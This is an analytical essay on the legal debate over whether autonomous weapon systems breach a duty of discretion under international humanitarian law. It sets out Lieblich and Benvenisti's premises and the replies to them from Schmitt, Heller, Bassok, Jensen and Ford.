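# Responses to Eliav Lieblich's argument that autonomous weapons breach a duty of discretion

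## The argument and the debate it entered

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so nobody picks the particular truck or person it hits. Since about 2012, lawyers, ethicists and governments have disputed whether a state may use such a weapon in war. Most of them start from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. The attacker must also do everything feasible to verify that the law does not protect the target (Brehm 2019, *Targeting people*), and must spare anyone who is surrendering or who is wounded and defenceless.

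Whether AWS already exist depends on how broadly the term is defined. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, at least sixteen states affirmed at a United Nations meeting in April 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist. The broad definition in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) covers anti-radiation missiles, autonomous point-defence systems and many loitering munitions (which circle until they find something to strike), and the war in Ukraine has brought many more such weapons into use.

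Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two Israeli scholars of international law, considered weapons that would work alone for long stretches, often among civilians, and make the choices that a soldier makes. In their book chapter *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), they argued that a state that uses such a weapon acts unlawfully. They based their argument on administrative law, which controls how officials use their powers.

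### Results against principle

The public debate was only a few years old. In November 2012 the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report opposing "killer robots". At about the same time the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring that autonomous weapons allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though senior officials could approve exceptions. Lieblich and Benvenisti took the directive as evidence that the weapons were coming, since the department would have no reason to restrict weapons it thought impossible to build.

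In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a paper for diplomats in Geneva drawn from the joint work, Lieblich (2016) describes a debate stuck in a loop. On one side are consequentialists, who judge the weapons by their results. Some favour AWS because a machine feels no fear, prejudice or sadism. Others oppose AWS because a machine cannot yet reliably tell a civilian from a fighter or weigh civilian harm against military gain, and because it lacks compassion. Neither group can refute the other, since opponents who point to a technical failing are told that engineers will fix it, and any story about a merciful soldier can be answered with one about a cruel soldier.

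Deontologists, on the other side, hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. They object to the nature of the decision-maker, or to the effect of a machine's decision on the dignity of the person it kills. Extreme cases are a problem for this view. If an AWS would kill ten civilians in an operation where human troops would kill twenty, the deontologist has to prefer the twenty deaths, solely because a machine would cause the ten. Lieblich adds that deontologists borrow ideas of justice and due process from peacetime without showing why they apply in war.

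Lieblich is a little hard on the consequentialists here. A military lawyer must decide whether a particular weapon is fit for use this year, and it doesn't help that engineers may one day fix its faults. The loop is mainly a problem for someone who wants an objection that will still hold when the technology is good. Lieblich and Benvenisti did want one, and the division they described has lasted. Heller (2023), who rejects the demand that killing in war remain a human activity, still sorts supporters of that demand into deontologists and consequentialists.

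### The five premises

Laid out in order, Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument runs as follows.

1. Modern wars mostly set a state against a non-state group, and a state that fights such a war exercises executive power over individuals.
2. Whoever exercises executive power over individuals has a duty of discretion, the duty to consider each case on its own facts before deciding. In war this duty informs the duty of constant care under IHL.
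3. The duty lasts until the last moment before the use of force.
4. A machine without metacognition, the ability to examine and revise one's own reasoning, cannot perform the duty.
5. A state that leaves the last decision to such a machine therefore binds its discretion in advance, which is unlawful.

The claim that war is a kind of executive action is the boldest of these, and Lieblich concedes that it breaks with tradition. The Lieber Code, which the Union government issued to its armies in 1863, treated citizens of the hostile country as part of the enemy, who had to expect the hardships of war. On that view, war is a fight between two collectives, and neither owes due process to the other's members. Lieblich and Benvenisti think this view is out of date because an advanced military now typically fights an armed group in a failing state or territory, where no accountable government stands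 between the attacker and the population. The attacker decides what happens to these people and may be the only party able to protect them. Lieblich infers that a state has "diagonal" responsibilities, which it owes directly to individuals on the other side.

He does not think the attacker must first control the territory. To support this, he cites *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights held Britain answerable under the European Convention for the deaths of civilians during its troops' operations in Basra. The ruling brings the law closer to his position but does not fully support it, because Britain was then an occupying power responsible for security in the city, whereas a state that sends an AWS across a border may have no such responsibility there.

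Lieblich also appeals to equal moral worth, arguing that a state may not treat foreign civilians in a way it would never treat its own. European Union law at the time gave everyone a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal effects and were based solely on automated data processing. He asks how states that limit what computers may decide about their own citizens can let computers decide whether foreigners die.

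### Discretion and its fetters

If war is executive action, an official has to exercise discretion, taking each decision in light of the purpose for which the law granted the power and the rights and interests of the people it affects in the circumstances. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, obliges the parties to a conflict to take constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. Lieblich calls this duty "reminiscent" of administrative discretion and argues that administrative law "should inform" how lawyers read it. This is a proposal about interpretation, since the treaty does not mention discretion. He makes a parallel proposal for international human rights law, which protects individuals against states and forbids arbitrary killing. Under his reading, a killing without discretion would count as arbitrary.

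An official who must consider each case may not promise in advance to decide every case the same way. Doing so binds the official's discretion, or "fetters" it in English legal terms. Lieblich relies on *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology*, a House of Lords decision reported in 1971. Parliament had given a ministry discretion to pay grants towards new industrial plant, and the ministry adopted a rule of paying nothing for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so the rule excluded them all.

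British Oxygen lost. The judges held that an authority with a mass of similar applications to handle may adopt a policy, even one so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided that it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The prohibition on fettering therefore allows officials to follow rules, as long as they stay open to reasons for departing from them. Applied to war, this reasoning does not rule out a general targeting policy, or writing one into software. The difficulty with an AWS is that once it is launched there may be nobody left to consider such reasons, whereas British Oxygen could at least put its case to the ministry.

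The timing in premise 3 matters because, if a commander could discharge the whole duty at headquarters, the absence of a listener later would not breach it. Lieblich argues that the duty binds commanders and their subordinates while they plan an attack and while they carry it out, up to the moment they pull the trigger. He relies on the more specific rules in Article 57(2), which require planners to verify their targets and attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. He also draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that soldiers need an active and continuing intention not to harm civilians. With no human in the loop, the AWS itself would have to exercise discretion at the last moment.

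Lieblich and Benvenisti say that an autonomous weapon system (AWS) cannot exercise discretion because it lacks metacognition. A guard with orders to shoot anyone who runs at the gate might see a boy chasing a ball and realise that whoever gave the order was not thinking of this. He notices that his rule has stopped serving its purpose, and he sets it aside. An AWS, on their account, applies the algorithms that its programmers gave it and cannot question them. Lieblich argues that the programmers could not solve this by telling it to freeze whenever a situation is too complex, because recognising a situation as complex is already a substantive decision that takes discretion.

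The argument depends partly on technological forecasts. The abstract of *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* limits the claim about machines to "at least in the foreseeable future", and Lieblich's Geneva paper has a similar proviso. An optimist who can imagine a machine with perfect aim could also imagine one with metacognition. But a record of low civilian casualties would not be enough to answer the argument, because Lieblich holds that acting on bound discretion is arbitrary in itself, whatever the outcome.

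Lieblich concludes that humans must make the final targeting decision whenever lives are at stake. He offers this as a definition of "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how far humans must be involved in a weapon's use of force. Diplomats had been using the phrase without agreeing on what it required.

Lieblich and Benvenisti give two justifications for the duty of discretion. The first is respect for the individual, since treating a person with the dignity due to a human being requires officials to consider that person's own case instead of applying a formula fixed in advance. The second is that decisions come out better over time if officials keep adjusting them, because nobody can foresee every situation in a complicated world. Lieblich calls the approach a middle way because a deontologist could have given the first justification and a consequentialist the second.

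Lieblich is more tentative about extending the duty beyond civilians, saying that it "might" apply to enemy troops. In a desert or on the open sea, an AWS might meet only enemy troops, whom the law has traditionally allowed a state to attack simply because they are troops. Lieblich answers that the moral case for attacking soldiers rests on the threat they pose, and that someone must still judge whether a given soldier has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight.

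### Publication and reception

The argument developed in stages. Lieblich's curriculum vitae (2024) lists a joint talk with Benvenisti, "A Regulatory Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems", in Florence on 25 April 2014. By September of that year they had posted a working paper, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014), *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Its abstract presents the duty of discretion alongside a right to due process. In the Cambridge University Press chapter, which appeared online on 5 August 2016, discretion had become the main ground and the title now included the word "unlawful". A companion article in Hebrew, *Robot Warfare and the Problem of Bound Discretion*, came out the same year.

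Between the working paper and the chapter, on 14 April 2016, Lieblich addressed experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss AWS. The programme from UNODA (2016), the UN's disarmament office, lists him on the human rights and ethics panel with Christof Heyns, the UN's rapporteur on unlawful killings and a leading proponent of the dignity argument.

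Some of the best-known defences of AWS predate all of this. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman published "Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers" in 2012 and a longer paper against a ban in 2013. They announced the longer paper on the legal site Lawfare, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, as a critique of the new campaign's empirical and moral assumptions. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013), defended the lawfulness of AWS and made an early version of the design-and-deployment objection, that humans already exercise the required discretion when they program and launch the weapon. Lieblich cites both pairs as opponents. Their papers are not replies to him and Benvenisti, though they may contain good answers to them.

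The argument has drawn few actual replies, and it seems to have made little impression at Geneva. Wareham gives it one sentence, then credits Lieblich with a warning that AWS make it easier to go to war. Acheson (2016), in *Out from the shadows*, attributes that warning to another panellist, Pablo Kalmanovitz, probably correctly, since Lieblich's written paper expressly leaves the subject aside. Fifteen states spoke in the discussion that followed, but in Wareham's summary none of them took up the duty of discretion. The most direct published response is Bassok (2020), *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, a short essay for the *Cornell Law Review*'s website. Bassok accuses Lieblich and Benvenisti of misunderstanding what a military order is.

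## Does the law of war impose a duty of discretion?

Lieblich and Benvenisti call AWS unlawful in the title of their chapter, and a lawyer who defends AWS will ask which rule they break. No treaty bans them by name. If they are unlawful, either the general rules on weapons prohibit them or the existing rules already contain something like a duty of discretion that other lawyers had overlooked.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

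Schmitt (2013) published an influential defence, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, three years before the chapter. He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing two sets of rules. One set concerns the weapon itself. An army that uses biological weapons breaks the law even if it harms only enemy troops, because the weapons themselves are unlawful. The other concerns how an attacker uses a weapon. A rifle is lawful, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it uses it unlawfully.

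Autonomy does not obviously make a weapon unlawful in itself. The law forbids weapons that cause combatants suffering with no military purpose, but a bullet causes no more suffering when software selects the target. The law also forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, which may include some AWS. Schmitt accepts that the law might prohibit some conceivable systems, but he wants lawyers to judge them one by one, and he thought it premature to ban weapons that had not "even left the drawing board".

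Lieblich attributes to Schmitt and Thurnher a strict version of the test, under which a ban requires proof that a weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances. Uses on the open sea or in an empty desert therefore matter. Suppose a navy sends an AWS to patrol open ocean and attack enemy warships. With no civilians present, the AWS cannot mistake one for a fighter, and there is no civilian harm to weigh against the military gain. If that use is lawful, AWS are not unlawful as a class, and their critics have to argue about particular uses.

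Armed forces already use AWS in roughly this way. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the targets are things such as missiles, radars and warships, civilians are generally absent, and a human often supervises. Dickinson's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Dickinson also counts more than thirty countries with systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. Lieblich and Benvenisti think a state owes discretion to individuals, so their argument doesn't rule out shooting down a rocket, but it could apply to an attack on a radar, which may have a crew. The ICRC also warns that states are loosening the limits on where they use AWS, and against what.

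Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman reach the same conclusion as Schmitt. They argue that a machine's selection of a target does not in itself violate the law, and that lawyers should ask whether the weapon can satisfy the ordinary rules in the setting where an army intends to use it. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), written with Daniel Reisner, they treat the existing law as something to adapt.

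In a 2017 handbook chapter, which Dickinson quotes at length, Anderson and Waxman define an AWS by its capacity for "selection among" targets, meaning that the machine itself generates a targeting decision through some form of computational reasoning. They leave out landmines, which nobody can aim, and concede that a weapon with a human supervisor may be autonomous in practice if "the human role is vanishingly small". Anderson and Waxman therefore accept the description of AWS that alarms Lieblich and Benvenisti, a machine deciding whom to attack, but see no breach of the law in it. The passages Dickinson quotes do not discuss the duty of discretion or name its proponents, and Schmitt's 2013 article was published too early to address either.

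Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, addresses premise 2 more directly. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, Jensen (2020) asks whether IHL requires human input when a weapon selects and engages a target. He considers the views of scholars and campaigners, but mainly those that states have expressed at the UN talks in Geneva. He concludes that the law does not currently require a human decision, because he finds no consensus among the states. He also urges states to keep developing autonomous weapons, which he expects to improve compliance with the law. A companion article, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020), describes a "complete lack of consensus" on human control.

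Jensen's conclusion follows only if states may do whatever no rule forbids. International lawyers commonly presume this. His method is sound for customary law, which comes from what states do and what they believe the law requires, so if states disagree about a supposed custom, there probably isn't one. The method works less well against an argument from a treaty. The parties to Additional Protocol I have already agreed to take constant care, and their later disagreement about autonomous weapons does not settle what those words mean. Jensen's argument still applies fully to the United States, which never joined the Protocol and so is bound by any duty of constant care only as custom.

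### Constant care and arbitrary killing

Article 57(1) does not specify who must take constant care, or how. Lieblich and Benvenisti use administrative law to answer these questions, and the article's wording partly supports them. "Constant" suggests a duty that continues after planning ends, which is part of what premise 3 requires, and "military operations" covers more than the moment of attack.

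But care can be taken without discretion. A railway takes care of its passengers by fitting brakes that stop a train automatically when the driver passes a red signal. This deliberately takes a decision away from the driver, and it makes the passengers safer. Lieblich would presumably answer that war is far less predictable than a railway, so rigid rules will eventually go wrong. That may be true, but it is a claim about which method spares more civilians, which returns the argument to the consequentialist debate that he and Benvenisti hoped to escape.

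Lieblich anticipates the objection that a bullet also binds discretion, since nobody can call it back. He replies that the interval between firing and impact is too short for circumstances to change, whereas an AWS may operate alone for long periods. This reply works less well for landmines, which may lie in place for years. Lieblich accepts the comparison and suggests that mines are "perhaps" indiscriminate because they bind discretion. He adds that a commander knows a mine is stupid and will limit its use accordingly, but may trust an AWS to make decisions.

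The second point is a good one about how people behave around clever machines. The first is hard to reconcile with the history of the law. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines negotiated a separate treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which binds only the states that join it. Anti-vehicle mines remain lawful, subject to restrictions. If IHL already forbade a state to decide in advance whom its weapons would kill, both kinds of mine should have been unlawful long before the convention. Treaties do sometimes restate existing rules, but that would not explain why anti-vehicle mines remain lawful.

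Lieblich's other legal basis is the human rights rule against arbitrary killing. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that this rule continues to apply in war, but that IHL, as the more specific law, determines which killings in combat are arbitrary. On that approach, Lieblich has to find a duty of discretion in IHL first, because he cannot use human rights law to add one. Even writers who want a legal requirement of human control are cautious. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, find "some support" for one in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law. They suggest that human rights law might count as the more specific law on problems that the drafters of IHL did not foresee.

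Both readings depend on premise 1, that a state at war exercises executive power over individuals. Since 2016, the European Court of Human Rights has moved both away from this premise and towards it. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), it held that a state does not exercise jurisdiction under the European Convention over people caught in the chaos of active fighting for control of territory. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), it held Russia responsible for planned military attacks in Ukraine, which is closer to Lieblich and Benvenisti's position.

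That help came from the war in Ukraine, though, and Lieblich regards wars between states as no longer typical. He derives the attacker's responsibilities partly from the absence of an accountable government on the other side, but Ukrainian civilians have a government. He can rely instead on the equal moral worth of foreigners, which does not depend on who governs them. The duty would then hold in every war, and his account of how war has changed would add very little to the argument.

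### Enemy soldiers

The case of an autonomous weapon in empty ocean still needs an answer, because the only people it meets may be enemy sailors. If their status alone makes them lawful targets, as the traditional rule holds, deciding whether they may be attacked requires no discretion.

Lieblich argues that someone who threatens a state still has some claims against it, since a state has administrative obligations even towards a known terrorist. He also argues that if soldiers are targets because they are presumed to be dangerous, that presumption can be wrong in a particular case, so "some kernel of discretion must remain".

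He finds further support in a dispute over whether soldiers must sometimes capture an enemy they could kill. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court held that the army should, where it can, arrest civilians who take part in hostilities rather than kill them. Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, later argued for a similar duty towards enemy soldiers, and Schmitt wrote a reply opposing him. Lieblich describes such challenges to the traditional rule as "perhaps, *de lege ferenda*", a legal term for the law as it ought to become.

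The protection of the wounded and the surrendering, however, is undoubtedly existing law. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. This rule applies at sea and in the desert, so even Schmitt's example of an empty ocean raises some legal questions. The navy would need some assurance that its machine could detect when a crew had surrendered.

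Article 41, though, requires an attacker to recognise surrendering and wounded people and hold fire. An AWS that did this reliably would comply, even if it could not examine its own reasoning. Lieblich and Benvenisti need the stronger claim that there are cases no description written beforehand will capture, such as a man who crawls out of a burning vehicle leaning on his rifle as a crutch. Such cases surely occur, and they show that recognising surrender is difficult and perhaps that machines will be bad at it for a long time. But this doesn't establish that the law demands discretion in the administrative sense, which includes asking whether the rule itself still serves its purpose.

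Lieblich also objects that battlefields without civilians are now too rare to matter. This does not answer Schmitt, whose argument needs only one lawful use. The objection is stronger as advice to governments, because a lawyer who has approved an AWS for the middle of the ocean has learned very little about whether to approve it for a town.

On the evidence so far, the duty of discretion is a proposal for new law. The law already imposes duties to verify targets, call off attacks and spare those who surrender, and a state that used an AWS unable to meet them would break the law whether or not administrative principles applied. A general duty to consider each person's case before killing them goes beyond these rules. Proposing such a duty is legitimate, since vague treaty terms often acquire their content from arguments of this sort. But it is too strong to call a weapon unlawful for breaking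 a rule that states have not yet accepted.

### Soldiers under orders

Lieblich and Benvenisti compare the machine with a soldier who exercises discretion until he pulls the trigger, but Or Bassok thinks no such soldier exists in law. He made this objection in his 2020 essay and restated it in *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel*, published in Just Security.

Bassok starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of orders. A friend's advice to sell a car is weighed against the reasons for keeping it, but an officer's order to hold a bridge gives the soldier two reasons: one to hold the bridge, and another not to act on his own opinion of whether it is worth holding. Raz calls the second an exclusionary reason. If soldiers could reopen the merits of each order, or how the commander reached it, they would not really be under orders. Bassok says that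 soldiers already function as autonomous weapon systems in this respect.

A soldier who commits a crime under orders may have a defence, but not if the order was manifestly unlawful. The leading Israeli case arose from Kafr Qasim, where in 1956 border police shot villagers who were coming home from work and did not know that a curfew had begun. The court said that the unlawfulness of a manifestly unlawful order should fly above it like a black flag. It meant "unlawfulness piercing the eye and revolting the heart", and expressly excluded defects that only a legal expert could detect.

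Bassok (2016) argues in *Missing in Action* that courts and scholars have confused two readings of the test for manifestly unlawful orders. On one reading, an order is manifestly unlawful if an ordinary person can work out that it breaks the law. On the other, it must be so repulsive that the soldier feels it is wrong before reasoning about it. If a major orders his driver to exceed the speed limit to reach a routine exercise on time, the driver must refuse under the first reading, because the order is plainly illegal, but must obey under the second, because speeding is not repulsive.

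The Israeli army's "early warning procedure" shows why the difference matters. Soldiers asked a Palestinian resident to walk to a neighbour's house and tell a wanted man inside to come out. Military lawyers and the Attorney General had approved this, and the army did it hundreds of times before the Supreme Court ruled it illegal in 2005. A soldier who thought about whether the order was legal would have obeyed, since the best-qualified lawyers had cleared it, but one who watched an unarmed man walk towards possible gunfire and booby traps might have refused.

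Bassok also distinguishes soldiers from machines on this basis, because a soldier, unlike an AWS, can feel revulsion at an order that every lawyer has approved. He thinks Lieblich and Benvenisti are wrong to locate the difference in administrative discretion. If they were right, the difference would disappear once lawyers had checked every order against administrative law, and he believes it would remain.

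A dispute in Israel in 2023 partly supports Bassok. On the night of 9 May, the air force bombed the homes of three senior members of Islamic Jihad, killing them and ten civilians. Ran Goren, a retired general and fighter pilot, defended the crews, arguing that pilots do not know all the considerations behind a strike and may rely on a chain of command that includes lawyers. A few days later Eli Bachar, a former legal adviser to the security service Shin Bet, wrote that black flags flew over the order, the Israeli phrase for a manifestly unlawful order. Goren thinks that pilots do not exercise discretion over each killing and should not have to. But the episode also weakens Bassok's distinction. When lawyers have cleared the strike and the crew sees the target only on a screen, there may be little left to provoke revulsion. In the Just Security article, Bassok himself wonders whether the idea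 of an order that pierces the eye has become obsolete.

Used as an objection to the duty of discretion, Bassok's argument relies heavily on criminal law. A defence of superior orders excuses the soldier but does not make the attack lawful, and a state may breach IHL through an attack for which no soldier is guilty. Bassok recognises that whether a soldier must obey is a separate question from whether he will have a defence afterwards, but he treats them together because the distinction is of no use to a soldier who has just received an order. The distinction is still very useful for working out what the state owes the people it attacks.

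Orders also exclude fewer reasons than Bassok suggests. Article 57(2) requires a pilot who has orders to bomb a barracks, but finds a school there, to break off the attack. Bassok could fairly reply that this pilot is following a rule and has not reconsidered the merits of the mission. But the pilot can follow that rule only if someone, or something, is still checking the target.

Lieblich and Benvenisti could give a further answer, though it is an inference from their premises and not a published reply. The duty they describe falls on whoever exercises executive power, which in war means the state acting through its commanders. A ministry that refuses a grant does not bind its discretion just because the clerk who posts the letter has no say in the decision. Similarly, the duty could be met even if a private obeyed without weighing anything, provided that a commander had considered the case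 and could reconsider it.

This answer would require Lieblich to give up part of premise 3, because he says that the duty binds subordinates as well as commanders, up to the last moment. He would also have to explain why a commander's discretion is enough when a private carries out the order but not when an AWS does. The best explanation is probably that a private can radio back that the truck is full of children, and the commander can then change the order. A commander who has lost contact with an AWS will not hear about the children in time.

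### The UN talks in late 2026

States could settle the matter by treaty, but three years of work under the UN weapons convention have produced no binding rule on human judgement. The December 2025 draft by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS), its *Rolling Text* (2025), included a provision on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would have allowed the weapons only where their use complied with IHL. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls that report heavily watered down. The convention's 128 member states met in November to decide what should follow but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous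 weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to Løvold, they undertook only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia had reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Reuters had reported in March, in a story carried by ThePrint, that Russia and the United States were among the states arguing that existing law was sufficient.

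## Can discretion be exercised at design and deployment?

If states accepted a duty of discretion, a defender of AWS could say that armies using these weapons would already be fulfilling it, because engineers use their judgement to decide what the software will attack and a commander uses judgement to decide where and when to launch it. This design-and-deployment objection targets the last two premises of Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument, that a machine without metacognition cannot exercise discretion and that a state relying on such a machine binds its own discretion.

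### The programmer and the commander

In their version of the objection, Schmitt and Thurnher concede that much of IHL calls for subjective judgements, such as the value of destroying a bridge, how many civilian deaths would be too many for it, and how much doubt about a target is tolerable. They think machines are unlikely to be able to make these judgements in the foreseeable future, which is close to what Lieblich and Benvenisti say. But Schmitt and Thurnher deny that machines have to make them, because humans will continue to do so at an earlier stage.

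In the first stage, programming, the programmer considers the relevant variables and turns them into numbers that software can compare with its sensor readings. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of doubt about whether a person is a fighter. A small figure may be a child, so small size lowers the computed likelihood that the target is lawful, while carrying a weapon raises it. The programmer then sets the level of doubt at which the machine must not fire. Schmitt and Thurnher compare these settings to rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may shoot, and expect armies to make the settings stricter than the law requires.

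They call the commander's order to launch the "decisive juncture". A commander has to know the weapon's range and blast radius, and the values the programmer built into it, which the commander could ideally adjust. More doubt may be reasonable during a battle than in a quiet district. If the settings are fixed and wrong for the place, the commander may not use the weapon there.

The objection is stronger when it locates discretion in the commander rather than the programmer. A programmer may work years before the war, with no particular village in mind, so it is hard to see how she considers anyone's case. Control may not even rest with a single programmer. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) describes control over military AI as spread among programmers, the workers who label training data and the people who use the system. A commander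 can at least consider a particular place and time, with a map and an intelligence report.

### Heller on who decides

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and denies that the machine decides anything. He imagines a weapon that fires if its camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keeps searching. When this weapon kills, Heller says, "a human has decided to kill", because humans determined what kinds of people and objects it would attack. It only looks as if it has a will of its own, because nobody can list in advance the targets it will fire at.

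In a footnote, Heller quotes Lieblich and Benvenisti's claim that a machine unable to alter its algorithms by anything like human learning does not truly exercise discretion, because determinations that humans made beforehand control its "inner deliberation". Heller uses this to support his view that an AWS is only an instrument of the people who build and launch it, whereas Lieblich and Benvenisti had used it to argue that launching one is unlawful.

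Both uses are legitimate, because they answer different complaints. Heller is arguing with writers such as Armin Krishnan, who finds killer robots frightening because they make life-and-death decisions in place of a human. Pointing out that a human did decide is a good answer to Krishnan. Lieblich and Benvenisti never denied that, and object instead that the human decided too early. A human official wrote the £25 rule in *British Oxygen*, and the ministry would still have fettered its discretion if it had refused to hear the company at all. Their objection becomes stronger if humans fixed everything that the machine will do, since nobody is left to reconsider once the weapon is in the air.

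Writing about administrative law in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, McCann (2023) argues that an algorithm is not itself a site of discretion, as Heller would say, but that relying on one can fetter officials' discretion, as Lieblich and Benvenisti would say.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, make the point about timing against Heller without using administrative law. They ask whether programming a system whose actions nobody can know exactly is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that all weapons and all soldiers make errors, and asks what the moral objection would be if the machine's unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians. This reply challenges the value of deciding in the moment, but it does not show that the programmer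 or the commander has made such a decision.

### Can a commander foresee enough?

Lieblich replies briefly to the programmer's version of the objection that discretion exercised during programming is not exercised in real time, so the objection only restates the problem. His discussion of a rescue machine armed to protect itself illustrates this. A simple rule seems to justify the machine in shooting an attacker, because whoever destroys it also kills the person it was about to save. Lieblich accepts this for a schematic case, but says that in a real one it takes significant discretion to establish that this is what is happening. The attacker might be a frightened neighbour who has mistaken the machine for an enemy weapon.

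Lieblich also responds to the claim that commanders can exercise discretion when they deploy an AWS. He argues that they probably cannot predict how it will operate, and that people tend to rely too heavily on computers. If a commander could foresee exactly how the weapon would operate, it would be too simple to meet the complex standards of IHL. And if someone could significantly adjust it up to the last minute, then "possibly, the system is not autonomous at all". It seems to follow that no weapon can be autonomous, lawful and subject to the commander's discretion all at once.

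The last step depends partly on how autonomy is defined. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further input, even if a supervisor can override it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that no definition is universally accepted and that most writers treat autonomy as a spectrum. Lieblich and Benvenisti could drop the word "autonomous" without losing much, but their argument would then apply only to weapons that nobody can adjust once they are on their way, a narrower conclusion than the chapter's title suggests.

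They would still have to say how much supervision is enough. Schwarz and Renic describe targeting systems whose operators may have to approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Bo cites a report on Lavender, a system that marks people for attack, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure that it was male. These systems are not AWS, since a human authorises every strike, but operators working this quickly hardly seem to be considering each case on its own facts. Lieblich's demand that humans make the final decision therefore does not guarantee that they exercise discretion.

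The claim that a foreseeable weapon must be too crude is the weakest part of the reply. A commander needs to foresee only what a weapon might hit, not exactly how it will operate. For example, a weapon might search two square kilometres of dry lake bed for fifteen minutes and attack only vehicles emitting the signal of a particular air-defence radar. The commander cannot say which vehicle it will choose. But if reconnaissance shows that there are no civilians on the lake bed, and none could reach it within fifteen minutes, he has considered every attack the weapon is likely to make. The weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but it doesn't need to there. Lieblich's dilemma depends on the weapon supplying all the sophistication that IHL requires, but in this case the commander supplies most of it by choosing the place and time.

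Geoffrey Corn, an American expert on military law, makes a similar point about existing weapons in the same volume as Lieblich and Benvenisti's chapter. In *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), he compares the anti-personnel landmine with the Phalanx, which automatically shoots at missiles approaching a warship. Neither can tell a lawful target from a civilian. Many states have banned the mine, but the Phalanx has caused no comparable alarm because almost nothing except an attacking missile approaches a warship fast and low over the sea.

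Limits of this kind also help where the facts keep changing. Ford (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, imagines three autonomous weapons, each sent to destroy a different enemy battalion's tanks. As one battalion loses tanks, the other battalions' tanks become more valuable, which changes how much civilian harm the law would permit in destroying them. A weapon that tracks only its target battalion will not detect this change. Ford suggests linking the weapons so that each can track losses in all three battalions, having operators send updates, or keeping a human in charge. His last suggestion, which Lieblich's reply leaves out, is to give the weapon a short task, such as destroying five tanks and returning, because the tanks' value is unlikely to shift much in that time.

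Heller would add that IHL is less complex than its reputation suggests. He argues that most of its distinctions depend on things anyone can see, such as a uniform, a tank or raised hands, and that a fairly simple machine might learn to recognise these. He admits exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. But such exceptions are common in a town at war, and a commander can't rule them out by limiting the area where the weapon operates. The limited weapon therefore answers Lieblich and Benvenisti on the lake bed, but does little to answer them in the town.

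### Shells, torpedoes and loitering weapons

Lieblich excuses bullets and shells because they land too soon for circumstances to change. A hypothetical case tests how far this distinguishes them from autonomous weapons.

An enemy truck carrying a mortar is parked at an abandoned farm. A drone shows no civilians nearby, but families fleeing a town pass the farm at random times, on average one family every half hour. The commander can fire a shell that will land in 40 seconds, or launch a loitering weapon that will search the area for two hours and attack any truck carrying a mortar. The chance that a family arrives before the shell lands is about 2 per cent, while the chance that at least one arrives during the two hours is about 98 per cent.

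The commander has looked at the farm once in either case. That look is good evidence about the moment when the shell lands, but almost worthless for the loitering weapon's second hour. So Lieblich and Benvenisti are right that the two cases differ in an important way. Some defenders of AWS agree. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a decision to launch generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after a human last programmed it, because people's daily movements change and the commander's information goes out of date. Ford thinks that someone who took care at launch but then ignored a weapon while it loitered for months would breach the duty of constant care. He also says that if a missile has a video feed and can be aborted, the operator has to watch the feed.

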